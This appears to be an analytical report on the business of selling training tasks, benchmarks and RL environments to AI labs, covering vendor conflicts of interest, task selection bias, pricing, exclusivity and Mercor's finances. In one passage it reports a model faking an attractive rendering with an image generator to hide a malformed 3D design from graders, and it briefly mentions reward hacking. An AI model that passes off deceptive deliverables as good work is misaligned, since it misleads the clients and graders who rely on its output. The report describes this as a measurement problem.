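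The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relies on human graders because its projects include animations, floor plans and 3D models. The researchers found that detailed rubrics often weren't enough, since a design could satisfy every line and still look unprofessional. Graders reached the same verdict about 94% of the time. They also had to explain each verdict in writing, and the researchers sorted the reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. An AI deliverable could have several faults. About 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete (one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes), 18% had corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed its appearance between views.

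Mazeika and colleagues also noticed that agents often failed to check their own work. The index's developers later reduced this without any training data by adding a second agent, which inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this improves results and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in a set-up that included the second agent. The set-up also had more software and allowed up to 24 hours per project, so the rise from 2.5% isn't all due to better models. The score had reached 41.3% by November, according to results Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

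The index also tested an AI judge as a replacement for its human graders. The judge was tuned until its average for four older models and agents matched the human average of about 3%, but it was far too generous to two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the design was malformed. A vendor that checks a grader on a model before training, then uses it on the improved model, could make the same error and overstate the improvement.

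### Whether labs act on the findings

Model developers use vendors' tests to measure models. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, uses APEX-Agents results as evidence of persistence in long professional tasks. Anthropic published its score on the Remote Labor Index. Mercor says it tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 before their launches, which would have required early access. But a test shortly before launch probably comes too late to affect that model's training.

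The evidence that labs change their training in response is less direct. Amazon's Nova models rose from 4% to 27% in CoreCraft between versions, and Ritchie and colleagues infer that targeted training can repair basic weaknesses. Amazon may well have done such training, but the scores don't show what it trained on or whether it had seen Surge's analysis. Cai says his finance results go into a report for labs about which failures to address, but he doesn't say what any lab did with it. A lab has little reason to announce that it bought data to fix an embarrassing fault, so public sources may understate how often this happens.

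Some evidence also suggests that labs distrust the best-known tests. Cai, writing as seanzcai in January 2026, said that Anthropic paid little attention to popular benchmarks, and he called several of them unrealistic, including Mercor's APEX. If he was right then, Anthropic seems to have since found at least some use for vendors' tests, even if only in publicity, because it gave Mercor early access and used the Remote Labor Index.

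### Selling both the test and the training data

Cai describes a business practice he thinks is common. A vendor hires experts and uses a chatbot to invent plausible tasks. The experts solve them, and the vendor keeps the tasks where a model's answer differs from theirs. It publishes these as a difficult benchmark, then sells data for improving on it. Cai adds that when models do well, some vendors make the tasks harder so that there still seems to be a lot to improve. He offers evaluations of his own, so he too gains if buyers distrust public benchmarks. But the problem he describes can arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

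Keeping only the tasks that a model fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. Suppose experts write 1,000 tasks, and 50 have an error in the rubric that fails every correct answer. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks fails the other 190 and all 50 broken ones. If the vendor keeps only these failures, the share of broken tasks rises from 5% to 21%. With a stronger model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, just over half of the kept tasks are broken. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59% of the problems that its model had struggled with, which fits this pattern.

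Choosing tasks because a model failed them can make its score rise without any training. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will fail about 50 of them in one run. If a vendor keeps only those 50, the model's score on them starts at zero, but the same model will pass about 25 when it tries them again. To avoid this, the vendor has to measure the "before" score in a new run after choosing the tasks.

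Mercor's task writers could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and "adversarially iterate", as Vidgen and colleagues put it. All three models later scored about 18%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers hadn't used, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. The writers may have found weaknesses particular to the first three models. But GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (fragments of text) as Gemini 3 Pro, which could also explain the higher scores. Three other models that the writers hadn't used scored lower than the first three.

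In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) couldn't tell how much this process had made the benchmark's tasks differ from ordinary work. They also suspected that Mercor's set-up made models look weaker than they were. It offered 79 tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming libraries that the models probably already knew how to use. Scores lowered in this way would exaggerate the need for training data.

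CoreCraft shows how much a score depends on the vendor's choice of tasks. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 passed 61% of the tasks in Ritchie and colleagues' study and 29.7% in Mehta and colleagues' later one. Surge had added new tasks by then and may also have graded more strictly. A test-maker has good reason to add harder tasks as models improve, because strong models get similar scores on an easy test. But Surge also sells training data, and lower scores help it advertise that data.

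The harder tasks are useful for training only if models can learn from them. seanzcai distinguishes tasks that a model fails at first but sometimes solves within 30 tries from tasks that it never solves in 200, which he calls a benchmark and not a training target. A vendor that claims to have found a weakness worth paying to fix could publish the model's success rates within 30 and 200 tries.

### Secret tests, other people's tests and outside checks

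One answer to the conflict is to keep the test secret. The Remote Labor Index withholds 230 of its 240 projects. Mercor's earlier test of professional reasoning, described in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), has 400 private cases and 100 separate public examples. Secrecy stops a lab from training on the test by accident or on purpose. It protects less against the vendor, whose staff know the questions and could write training tasks that resemble them, even unintentionally. *APEX Benchmarks*, the page with Mercor's scores, also advertises more than 50,000 training tasks by the same network of experts.

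APEX-Agents was public from the start, so outsiders can check it, but labs can also train on it. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the entire dataset as open but later says the full task set stays private so that nobody can train models on it. The second statement may refer to Mercor's other tests.

Mercor has written new tasks in the style of well-known benchmarks to find out whether models do better on public questions than on unseen ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4% on the public version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 67.7% on Mercor's. The model may have learned the public answers, or Mercor's questions may be harder. Mercor's versions certainly don't always match the originals in difficulty, since Claude Opus 5 scored 61.0% on its version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, and 52.0% on the original. Comparing models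 on the same new tasks is more informative. On Mercor's version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Fable 5 dropped from 95.9% to 78.7%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed at about 83%. Harder tasks alone wouldn't easily explain that difference, though chance may have contributed, since this version has only 50 tasks.

Gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence than gains on a vendor's own, because the vendor didn't choose the questions. Surge and Mercor both reported gains on Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across many applications. Vendors can still choose which outside benchmarks to report, so a sceptic could ask them to name the benchmarks before training begins.

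Outside replication would resolve more of the doubts. Mercor has published the tasks and the program that runs them, so another group can rerun the tests with a different harness or without the tasks it considers faulty. Brand and Burnham reviewed the design but didn't rerun the tests. The Remote Labor Index is partly independent, because its projects are real jobs and a non-profit helped to develop it. But Scale, which sells training data, runs the human grading, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden projects. The index also leaves out work that graders couldn't easily judge on a screen, which Brand and Burnham think tilted it towards multimedia, where models were weak.

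Cai advises researchers not to let a vendor define what counts as competence, even when they buy its tasks. A lab can already use the vendor's analysis to choose data, then measure the trained model on tasks that the lab's own experts wrote and the vendor has never seen.

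## When labs want a research partner and when they do not

A research partner charges a lab to study a model's failures, choose which tasks to make, and test whether those tasks help. The lab's own staff could often do this work. Most people who argue publicly that labs want this help sell it or invest in companies that do. The labs have said much less, but in their job advertisements they describe fairly precisely who makes which decisions.

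### Buyers who don't know what to order

seanzcai's argument for thought partners starts from researchers who have money to explore but don't yet know what data they want. One who wants a model to handle insurance claims, say, may have no list of tasks to order because nobody has worked out which tasks would help. Researchers also want different things from one lab to the next, and sometimes from one team to the next. A central purchasing team can make this worse by adding a layer of people between the researcher and the vendor, which he thinks is a large part of why many labs leave data budgets with researchers. In January 2026 he saw the most exploratory buying at OpenAI, where a vendor could do well by teaching its customer.

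In Wing VC's *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market*, the investor Chris Zeoli expects training to move from single exercises to workflows that run for hours across several applications, which nobody yet has an established way to build or grade. He argues that labs will therefore want vendors who help design the environments and test the graders, rather than only build on request. He predicts that the number of leading vendors will fall from about 20 young companies on similar footing to three to five by 2030. Venture capital firms make most of their money from a few start-ups that grow very large, so an investor would also hope for this outcome.

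Uncertainty doesn't always lead a buyer to a partner, though. Jemma White of Prolific, the platform that lets clients choose their own participants, told Asplund that even the frontier labs don't fully know what they will need in five years. She sees this as a reason for self-service, because a customer with an urgent need can launch a study and have data the same day, without scoping a project or negotiating terms. White is selling that service, but her reasoning is sound for ratings and short answers. If an order is small and comes back by evening, a wrong guess does little harm, and the researcher may learn more from three attempts than from a long discussion with a vendor. An imitation accounting system that takes engineers weeks to build costs much more to get wrong, so advice beforehand is worth more.

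### Quality that a buyer can't see in the file

The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. He said the main bottleneck people see is keeping quality up while growing. A researcher at one of the newer labs agreed, saying that contractors need motivating and that someone has to make sure they aren't just using chatbots. The founder has more reason than the researcher to stress the difficulty, since customers pay him to deal with it.

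OpenAI's projects show how much supervision contractors can need. Some involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Reviewers look for AI-written work by judging the overall pattern, including repeated words and suspiciously fast work. They may not use detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and they may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help the contractor hide it next time. Several people have lost their jobs through these reviews. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

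Every row in that contractor's file would look like an ordinary preference, so a lab could catch the problem only by paying other people to judge the same answers or by watching how the work was done. seanzcai says that data buyers rarely have an outside audit, so vendors can often pass off poor data as good. He recommends that vendors document where their data came from and how they checked it, and train a model on it before delivery.

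Training a model on a sample gives the buyer evidence that inspection can't. But it would probably miss a few raters answering at random among hundreds. Catching them takes close supervision, which a pure data provider with good reviewers could do as well as a research partner, or better. The buyer's disadvantage may also be shrinking, if White is right that model developers now notice poor data much sooner than they used to.

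### What faulty tasks cost in compute

The best-known argument about money comes from Mechanize, which sells carefully made software tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the price that xAI charged customers for its model Grok 4, $15 per million tokens of output. They treat this as what a lab gives up when it uses its computers for training instead of selling answers. They then assume that each attempt at a task will take 500,000 tokens, that the lab makes 64 attempts per training run, as DeepSeek did for R1, and that it reuses each task in five runs:

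0.5 million tokens × $15 × 64 attempts × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

The following comparison uses that estimate with invented prices and fault rates. A lab needs 1,000 tasks and can choose between two vendors.

| | Cheaper vendor | More careful vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $500 | $800 |
| Faulty tasks | 300 | 50 |
| Cost of the tasks | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Compute wasted on faulty tasks | $720,000 | $120,000 |
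| Tasks plus wasted compute | $1,220,000 | $920,000 |
| Sound tasks | 700 | 950 |

By paying 60% more per task, the lab saves $300,000, gets 250 more sound tasks, and avoids whatever harm the extra faulty tasks would have done to the model.

The result depends heavily on the figure of $2,400 of compute per task. That figure assumes attempts of 500,000 tokens, which Erdil and colleagues forecast in August 2025 for a year later. They estimated that a typical attempt then took about 100,000 tokens, and at that length the same formula gives $480 per task. The cheaper vendor would then cost $644,000 and the careful one $824,000, including wasted compute. The two totals are equal when compute costs $1,200 per task. If vendors are instead compared on total spending, tasks plus compute, for each sound task, the careful vendor is the better buy when compute costs more than $340 per task. A lab with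 idle computers should use a figure below the retail price, because it gives up less by training on them.

The lab could also buy the $500 tasks and look for the faults before training. At Auriel Wright's pace, reading one attempt at each of the 1,000 tasks would take 150 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic advertised a job called *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling*, which involves building environments and catching reward hacking, at $350,000 to $850,000 a year, or roughly $175 to $425 an hour. At that rate, the check would cost $26,000 to $64,000. If the check found every fault, the lab would have 700 sound tasks at $750 to $805 each, compared with about $970 each from the careful vendor once its wasted compute is included.

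That condition may not hold, because many faults don't show up in a single attempt. Reading ten attempts at every task would take 1,500 hours and raise the cost of a sound task to between $1,090 and $1,625. So checking in-house is cheaper than using the careful vendor only when faults are easy to spot. The lab's researchers may also have more useful work to do in that time.

The calculation is a reason to choose careful vendors, but they need not be research partners. Erdil and colleagues expect labs to rely on full-time experts who spend months writing tasks and building up knowledge of the work, and suppliers with deep expertise and rigorous validation to win. They don't mention studying the customer's model. They also predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but most of the prices people later gave Barber and Denain were between $200 and $2,000.

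Research can also prevent waste on tasks that are sound but that the lab's model already passes every time. A vendor can leave these out if it has studied that model or one close to it, but even a careful vendor can't identify them by testing only on a much weaker model.

### People who know both the job and the training

Zeoli says vendors that work on long workflows need engineering to run and replay thousands of attempts, machine learning research to design rewards and diagnose failures, and judgement about when to use people rather than automation and which task variations will teach the model something. Few people have all of these skills, and he thinks the teams that do will get further ahead of the rest.

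Labs' behaviour partly supports him. seanzcai noticed that environment companies founded by recent lab researchers easily got contracts right away. He describes much of the trade as reselling machine learning engineers' talent. In China, 虎嗅网 reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was discussing an investment of about $300 million in September 2026, reportedly led by Alibaba. Its founder, Li Kuan, had trained models and made training material for Alibaba's Qwen group. The talks suggest that investors value this background, though Alibaba would also be a natural customer. Anthropic calls the environment job it advertised "unique" because it combines research, data operations and project management, and the salary suggests that people who can do all three are hard to find.

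But people who make tasks for a living don't all agree that research experience is what's scarce. A founder told Barber and Denain that knowing the field and being very good at prompting matter more for creating tasks than machine learning skills do. A researcher at a newer lab thought a very heavy user of Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limit of what models can do. Another researcher stressed the importance of knowing how people use the tools.

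These views are compatible if different people write the tasks and design the training. A tax accountant can find a request that the model fails at, and an engineer can work out how to grade the answers. They need to talk to each other but don't have to work for the same company, so a lab that already employs the engineer may want a vendor to supply only the accountant.

Biology is harder to divide up like this. Kourabi and Patel point out that expert-labour firms such as Mercor have neither the laboratories nor the machine learning systems to supply biological data in large amounts. One experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, whereas an AI lab can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. Kourabi and Patel see an opening for companies like Medra, which is building a robotic laboratory to produce experimental data for model developers. Such a company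 has to know which experiments are worth running, because failed ones are expensive for its customer.

### The move towards raw data

The strongest evidence against research partners comes from seanzcai, who also makes the case for them. He wrote in January 2026 that many top labs had begun to prefer buying raw data to treating vendors as thought partners and suppliers of environments. He blamed the poor quality of newer vendors' environments.

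He uses "raw data" to mean records of real work, kept as close as possible to what the professional did, such as a replay of someone's screen with a note of what they were trying to achieve. Some labs have built their own environments and systems for turning such records into training material, so they need only the records. He also argues that exercises invented by hired experts had become too easy. By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve most invented coding tasks on the first attempt, so watching real programmers was almost the only way to find harder tasks that mattered.

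Anthropic's own recruitment is consistent with this. In a job advertisement open in January 2026, Anthropic looked for an engineer to design environments for office work, and said that much of this work "requires targeted training on real organizational data and workflows". Anthropic would need to get the data from somewhere, but its own engineer would turn it into an environment.

seanzcai doesn't name the labs that changed their buying or say how much they bought before and after. He may also benefit from the shift he describes. In his 2026 talk, Cai announced that he was working with companies to earn money from the data their business produces, which is exactly what a buyer of raw data wants.

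If he is right that labs lost patience with partners because the environments were bad, a vendor with good ones could win them back. He expects labs to have the most confidence in vendors that specialise in one field, have strong quality checks and employ engineers who can train models on the vendor's own data. However, a lab that has spent a year building its own environments and hiring people to run them has less need for a partner, even a very good one.

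### Many vendors and one format

Cai reports that each lab works with 20 to 30 vendors because labs don't trust any one supplier to maintain quality as it produces more. He expects this to last, which contradicts Zeoli's forecast of a few trusted leaders. Neither gives enough evidence to settle the question. A lab could have two or three close partners and 25 ordinary suppliers, but with 30 vendors, its researchers can't spend much time thinking through problems with each one.

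Standard formats let a lab manage many vendors. An environment in the required format runs on the lab's systems whoever made it, so the lab can replace a disappointing vendor without rewriting anything. Anthropic requires certain technical frameworks in most fields, and Kourabi and Patel believe it has also built a platform for dealing with its vendors. They say Anthropic probably wants environments to become a commodity, because competition lowers the price of the simpler ones. A crowded market also attracts investors, whose money in effect subsidises the lab's purchases.

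Anthropic is often a new company's first customer, they add, and sometimes gives it tips on building environments. In those cases the lab is teaching the vendor, which is the opposite of what the thought-partner argument implies. However, seanzcai says that Anthropic is known for seeking exclusive access when someone invents a new kind of environment, but otherwise buys raw data. This gives an inventive vendor a good position until the lab understands the new format well enough to write a specification and send it to other vendors.

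### In-house teams and secrecy

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been doing "substantially more in-housing". Saving the vendor's margin is an obvious motive. Secrecy is another, and it is a stronger reason to avoid a research partner than a labour supplier. A firm that studies the model's failures learns what the model can't do and what the lab plans to fix, while a firm that provides 50 accountants learns only that the lab is interested in accounting.

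Labs' treatment of Scale AI is the usual example. According to Kourabi and Patel, several labs mostly stopped using it after Meta's investment in June 2025 so that Meta wouldn't see which data they most wanted. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal. OpenAI may have wanted to play down its dependence on a company now partly owned by a competitor, but it apparently had other reasons to leave too.

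Labs with in-house teams still buy from outside vendors. White told Asplund that labs with their own annotators come to Prolific for a second opinion or for groups of people they lack, and that the choice is "almost always both". She has a commercial interest in saying this, but Mercor's revenue also suggests that labs are still buying from outside. It was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from model developers, according to a financial document reported by The Information and summarised by 茄子.

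Automation could change this. Zeoli concedes that if the whole process of making environments could run without people, frontier labs would build it themselves. A team at OpenAI already does some of this work. Its job advertisement *Program Manager, Human Data*, seen in August 2026, includes large-scale synthetic data and signals from people's use of OpenAI's products among the team's responsibilities, as well as specially commissioned human data.

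### How four labs buy

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described the buying habits of four labs. They work for a research firm with many industry contacts, and they present much of the following as belief, not confirmed fact.

| Lab | Outside vendors | Organisation inside the lab | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than a dozen environment companies, many of them new | Required frameworks and a platform for vendors | Code, then computer use and biology |
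| OpenAI | Fewer vendors than Anthropic, but higher spending on data | A human data team under construction | Many projects at once, including web browsing, mathematics and code |
| Google DeepMind | Bought separately by different research teams | No central buying of environments | Coding, computer use and machine learning tasks |
| xAI | Less reliance on them from the start | Its own AI tutors, with hiring increasing | Not described |

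In later job advertisements, Anthropic assigned the research partner's work to its own staff. The person hired for environment scaling would identify valuable tasks, design the rewards, manage vendors and measure the effect on the model. The *Data Operations Manager* would run the whole process "from requirements to production" and work with researchers on the strategy. By May 2026, Anthropic was hiring engineers for an internal platform that researchers, vendors and thousands of data labellers use every day. It wanted changes in data collection to take effect within hours or days, not months. A vendor working at that pace has to respond quickly to the lab's researchers and has little time for its own studies.

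That doesn't rule out closer relationships. Mercor's early access to Claude models for testing suggests more trust than an ordinary supplier would get.

OpenAI seems to have carried out the plan that Kourabi and Patel described while continuing to buy. In its job listing *Research Program Manager, Data Acquisition*, also seen in August 2026, the manager works out data needs with researchers, defines what counts as success, and gives vendors the context and standards they need. The manager in another OpenAI listing, *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, works between the research plans, outside vendors and trainers. The data acquisition role leaves an opening for outsiders with ideas, though the OpenAI employee decides which ideas to pursue. The job includes finding promising opportunities, and OpenAI welcomes experience of working with start-ups and their founders.

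OpenAI still gets a great deal of its labour from outside. Cox's September 2026 report describes thousands of contractors, at least two of whom worked through Mercor. When OpenAI began hiring former bankers for Project Mercury, an executive quoted by The Deep View, an AI newsletter, called it a shift towards "vertical integration", in which the lab would hire experts directly. But OpenAI said that suppliers still recruited and paid the experts, so it had taken over only the direction of their work.

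There is less evidence about Google. *Senior Product Manager, Gemini Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), a job posting from August, lists experience in curating datasets or generating environments as preferred, along with experience leading teams from several departments. Google may therefore be trying to coordinate work that different teams used to do separately, though one job posting can't establish that. According to 茄子, Google was still one of Mercor's main customers in July.

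The main sign of in-house work at xAI is its recruitment, which Barber and Denain cite as evidence that the company builds environments as well as employing tutors. We can infer little from this about what xAI asks of its vendors.

Job advertisements are biased too, because a company trying to attract an ambitious researcher will emphasise the decisions that person gets to make and is unlikely to admit that a vendor makes some of them. Still, buyers wrote these advertisements about their own organisations, and they consistently describe employees who set the requirements and judge the results. The claim that labs want outsiders to do this comes mainly from vendors and investors.

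### Where a partner is worth having

Labs are most likely to want a research partner when they enter a new field. A lab that first wants a model to plan laboratory experiments may not know which experiments to buy, what a useful record contains or how to score a plan. A company that has run such experiments can save it from expensive mistakes. Labs have little need for a partner when the task is fixing ordinary Python bugs, because they know the format, tests can grade the fixes, and public code supplies thousands of examples. A vendor that offers to investigate what a lab needs there mostly adds to the price. Labs need less of this help as they learn a field, so a successful partner may gradually make itself unnecessary.

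A lab has less need for a research partner when a program can check the work, because it can buy tasks from a vendor it doesn't know and test them with little effort. For a legal memo or an investment recommendation, the lab needs help defining a good answer, so a partner with real experts is more valuable. It's also harder to tell how good that partner is, so the lab should have another expert grade some of the results, even if that makes the partnership look less efficient.

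A lab with an exploratory request benefits more from a research partner when a wrong guess would be expensive, as with a large environment or a physical experiment. When guesses cost little, the researcher can try several through a fast supplier like Prolific. A lab with a fixed request needs neither a partner nor a supplier for quick trials. seanzcai makes this distinction for ready-made datasets, which labs buy when they have already decided what kind of data they want. In that case, a vendor's opinions are less useful than on-time delivery and a low error rate.

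The strength of the lab's own team probably matters most, because a strong team can make up for the other disadvantages. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people to choose tasks, design rewards and measure the effect, so an outside partner has to know something they don't. This is plausible in biology or a narrow profession, but less so in coding. The newer labs that Mercor also supplies, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, may have excellent researchers but too few to cover every profession. A partner could save them from building a large data team for each one.

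Chinese labs may offer research partners a similar opportunity. Kourabi and Patel thought most of them were still early in using large-scale RL, with Alibaba's Qwen using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese data companies are becoming more like research groups as demand moves from labels to tasks, environments and graders. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

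But a lab with little experience of RL is badly placed to judge a vendor's research. It may not notice that an impressive result came from a weak base model, or that the vendor chose the test after seeing the scores. The Chinese developers that now compare training with and without each batch of data can check a vendor's results themselves. A lab that can't yet run such comparisons would do well to start with a small order and pay someone independent to test it.

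## Prices, exclusive contracts and dependence on a few customers

Even a small order can cost a lab several hundred thousand dollars. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and the founder of an environment company said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter. Vendors don't publish price lists, so most known prices come from people in the industry.

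| Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody at Sequoia Capital's event, second half of 2026 |
| One record of a user's behaviour in an app, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | 虎嗅网, November 2026 |
| One record of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | 虎嗅网, November 2026 |
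| A copied website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| A contract with an environment vendor | Six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |

Much of a task's price pays for expert time. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour. Mercor pays the expert $1,500 and adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. Mercor also starts from the customer's goal, such as leading a certain benchmark, and estimates what reaching it is worth and how many tasks that would take.

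Foody quoted a price of $2,000 per legal task and said that certain labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At that price, the order would bring in $100 million. Mercor's revenue from all its customers in June was only about $167 million, so orders that large are probably rare or consist mostly of cheaper tasks.

Labs could afford to pay more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research and development computing in 2026. But a lab that can choose among many vendors has little reason to pay more than the going rate.

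### Selling to one lab or to several

A vendor can sell the same tasks to several labs or sell them exclusively to one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If the exclusive price is 4.5 times the ordinary price, a vendor needs at least five buyers to earn more from non-exclusive sales.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor spends $1,000 to make each of 1,000 tasks. It can sell them non-exclusively for $400 each or exclusively for $1,800 each.

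| Sale | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| One exclusive buyer | $1.8 million | $800,000 profit |
| One open buyer | $400,000 | $600,000 loss |
| Three open buyers | $1.2 million | $200,000 profit |
| Five open buyers | $2 million | $1 million profit |
| Ten open buyers | $4 million | $3 million profit |

Both prices fall within the usual range of $200 to $2,000, so two labs can pay very different amounts for the same work. The example leaves out the cost of adapting the tasks to each lab's systems, so open sale is a little less attractive than it looks here.

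A lab that buys a task exclusively for $1,800 instead of non-exclusively for $400 pays the extra $1,400 to keep the task from other labs. Exclusivity doesn't make the task more useful for training the lab's model, but it lets the lab use the task as a private test without worrying that a competitor has trained on it. A competitor can still order similar tasks from another vendor, so the lab may be buying only a head start. That head start is probably worth most when the kind of task is new, which fits seanzcai's observation that Anthropic seeks exclusivity for novel environments.

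An exclusive sale brings the vendor money sooner and removes the risk that a third or fourth buyer never appears. In return, the vendor gives up every later sale of those tasks. It probably also loses some advertising, since it can't publish the tasks or let a second customer try them.

Most environment start-ups have no more than three main customers, so at these prices they would do better to sell exclusively. Kourabi and Patel report that most do. Exclusivity makes sense for each contract, but it leaves a start-up with nothing to resell if its customer leaves.

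For its most important customers, Mercor has separate teams that make datasets the customer owns. It also sells ready-made datasets, mostly to newer labs, because Foody sees no sense in ten labs each paying to build the same thing.

Even a vendor that can sell the same data to several customers can sell it only once to each. According to 虎嗅网, a model developer that buys 100,000 records may rewrite them into 300,000, so it has no use for variations on the same material. To sell to that developer again, a vendor that has supplied data on one branch of law must move on to another.

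### Mercor's revenue and margins

Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. This was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the money came from model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs.

Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to contractors, which is about two thirds of the total, according to 茄子. On $614 million, contractors would receive roughly $410 million, leaving about $205 million for employees, computing, research and everything else. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

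These figures are consistent with Mercor's other disclosures. Mercor was paying contractors $4 million a day in August, which implies revenue of about $2.2 billion a year if contractors receive two thirds of revenue. Foody announced in July that annualized revenue, the current rate extended to a full year, had passed $2 billion in June. Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October.

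茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. On a task that sells for $2,000, a 56% margin would require the direct cost to fall to $880. Mercor could reach that margin by paying experts less, using AI to save their time, or selling more datasets to several customers. Charging more would also help, but that is difficult in a crowded market.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Part of the money goes to employees rather than the company, because the round included a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares. Mercor hasn't disclosed how large that part is, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

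The valuation is about seven times Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue. But if the company keeps only a third of that revenue after paying contractors, investors are paying about 20 times what it keeps. They must expect the margins to improve, the growth to continue, or both. The investors include Nvidia and Salesforce. Foody says Nvidia is also a customer, so it may have reasons to invest besides the expected return.

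### What happens when a large customer leaves

Mercor has already lost work from one large customer. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026 and had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* also reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach.

Foody told Fortune that every frontier lab had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). He also claimed that all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, were customers except Tesla. Meta is one of the seven, so he was apparently still counting it as a customer, but not as a frontier lab. Still, Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in the four months before the interview, so it can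 evidently survive losing a large customer while demand from the others is growing this fast.

Losing a large customer would hurt more in a flat market. If a customer that accounts for 30% of Mercor's revenue had left before the first half of 2026, revenue for that half would have been $184 million lower, but Mercor would also have paid contractors about $123 million less. The remaining $61 million would have had to come out of salaries, computing and profit. So contractors would bear most of the loss, and the company's research budget would be an obvious thing to cut to cover the rest.

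Being large does not protect a vendor much from losing its customers. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel, but several labs mostly stopped using it the next year, after Meta invested in it. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg cites Scale as proof that a business connecting labs with experts "can collapse overnight".

Smaller vendors can grow and shrink even faster. A column in The Information, *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, explains that contracts range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new company needs only a few to reach $10 million in annualized revenue. The annualized revenue of Fleet, an environment start-up, rose from $1 million to more than $60 million in months, a person familiar with its funding talks told The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying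 its latest quarter's revenue by four, so the $60 million is based on about $15 million in actual sales. If three customers each provided a third of those sales, losing one would cut the annualized figure by $20 million.

### Who pays for the research

A vendor that wants to work as a research partner has three main costs that a pure data provider can mostly avoid. It makes samples for a trial before it has a contract, it pays for the computing power to train a model on them, and it employs researchers to study the results.

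seanzcai complains that data companies' engineers spend too much time on "bakeoffs", in which vendors compete for a sale by building something for the buyer. He would rather have them automate quality checks. Ashiba Research's *State of data market* advises companies with valuable work records to sell paid pilots and never to give away raw samples that contain the hard part. The advice suggests that some buyers hope to get such samples free.

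The cost of free samples can be hard to recover. For example, if a task takes $1,500 of expert time and sells for $2,000, the vendor keeps $500 after paying the expert. Making 50 free samples for a trial costs $75,000, so a vendor that wins one trial in three spends $225,000 on samples for each contract. An order of 250 tasks would bring in $500,000 but leave only $125,000 after expert pay, which is $100,000 less than the samples cost.

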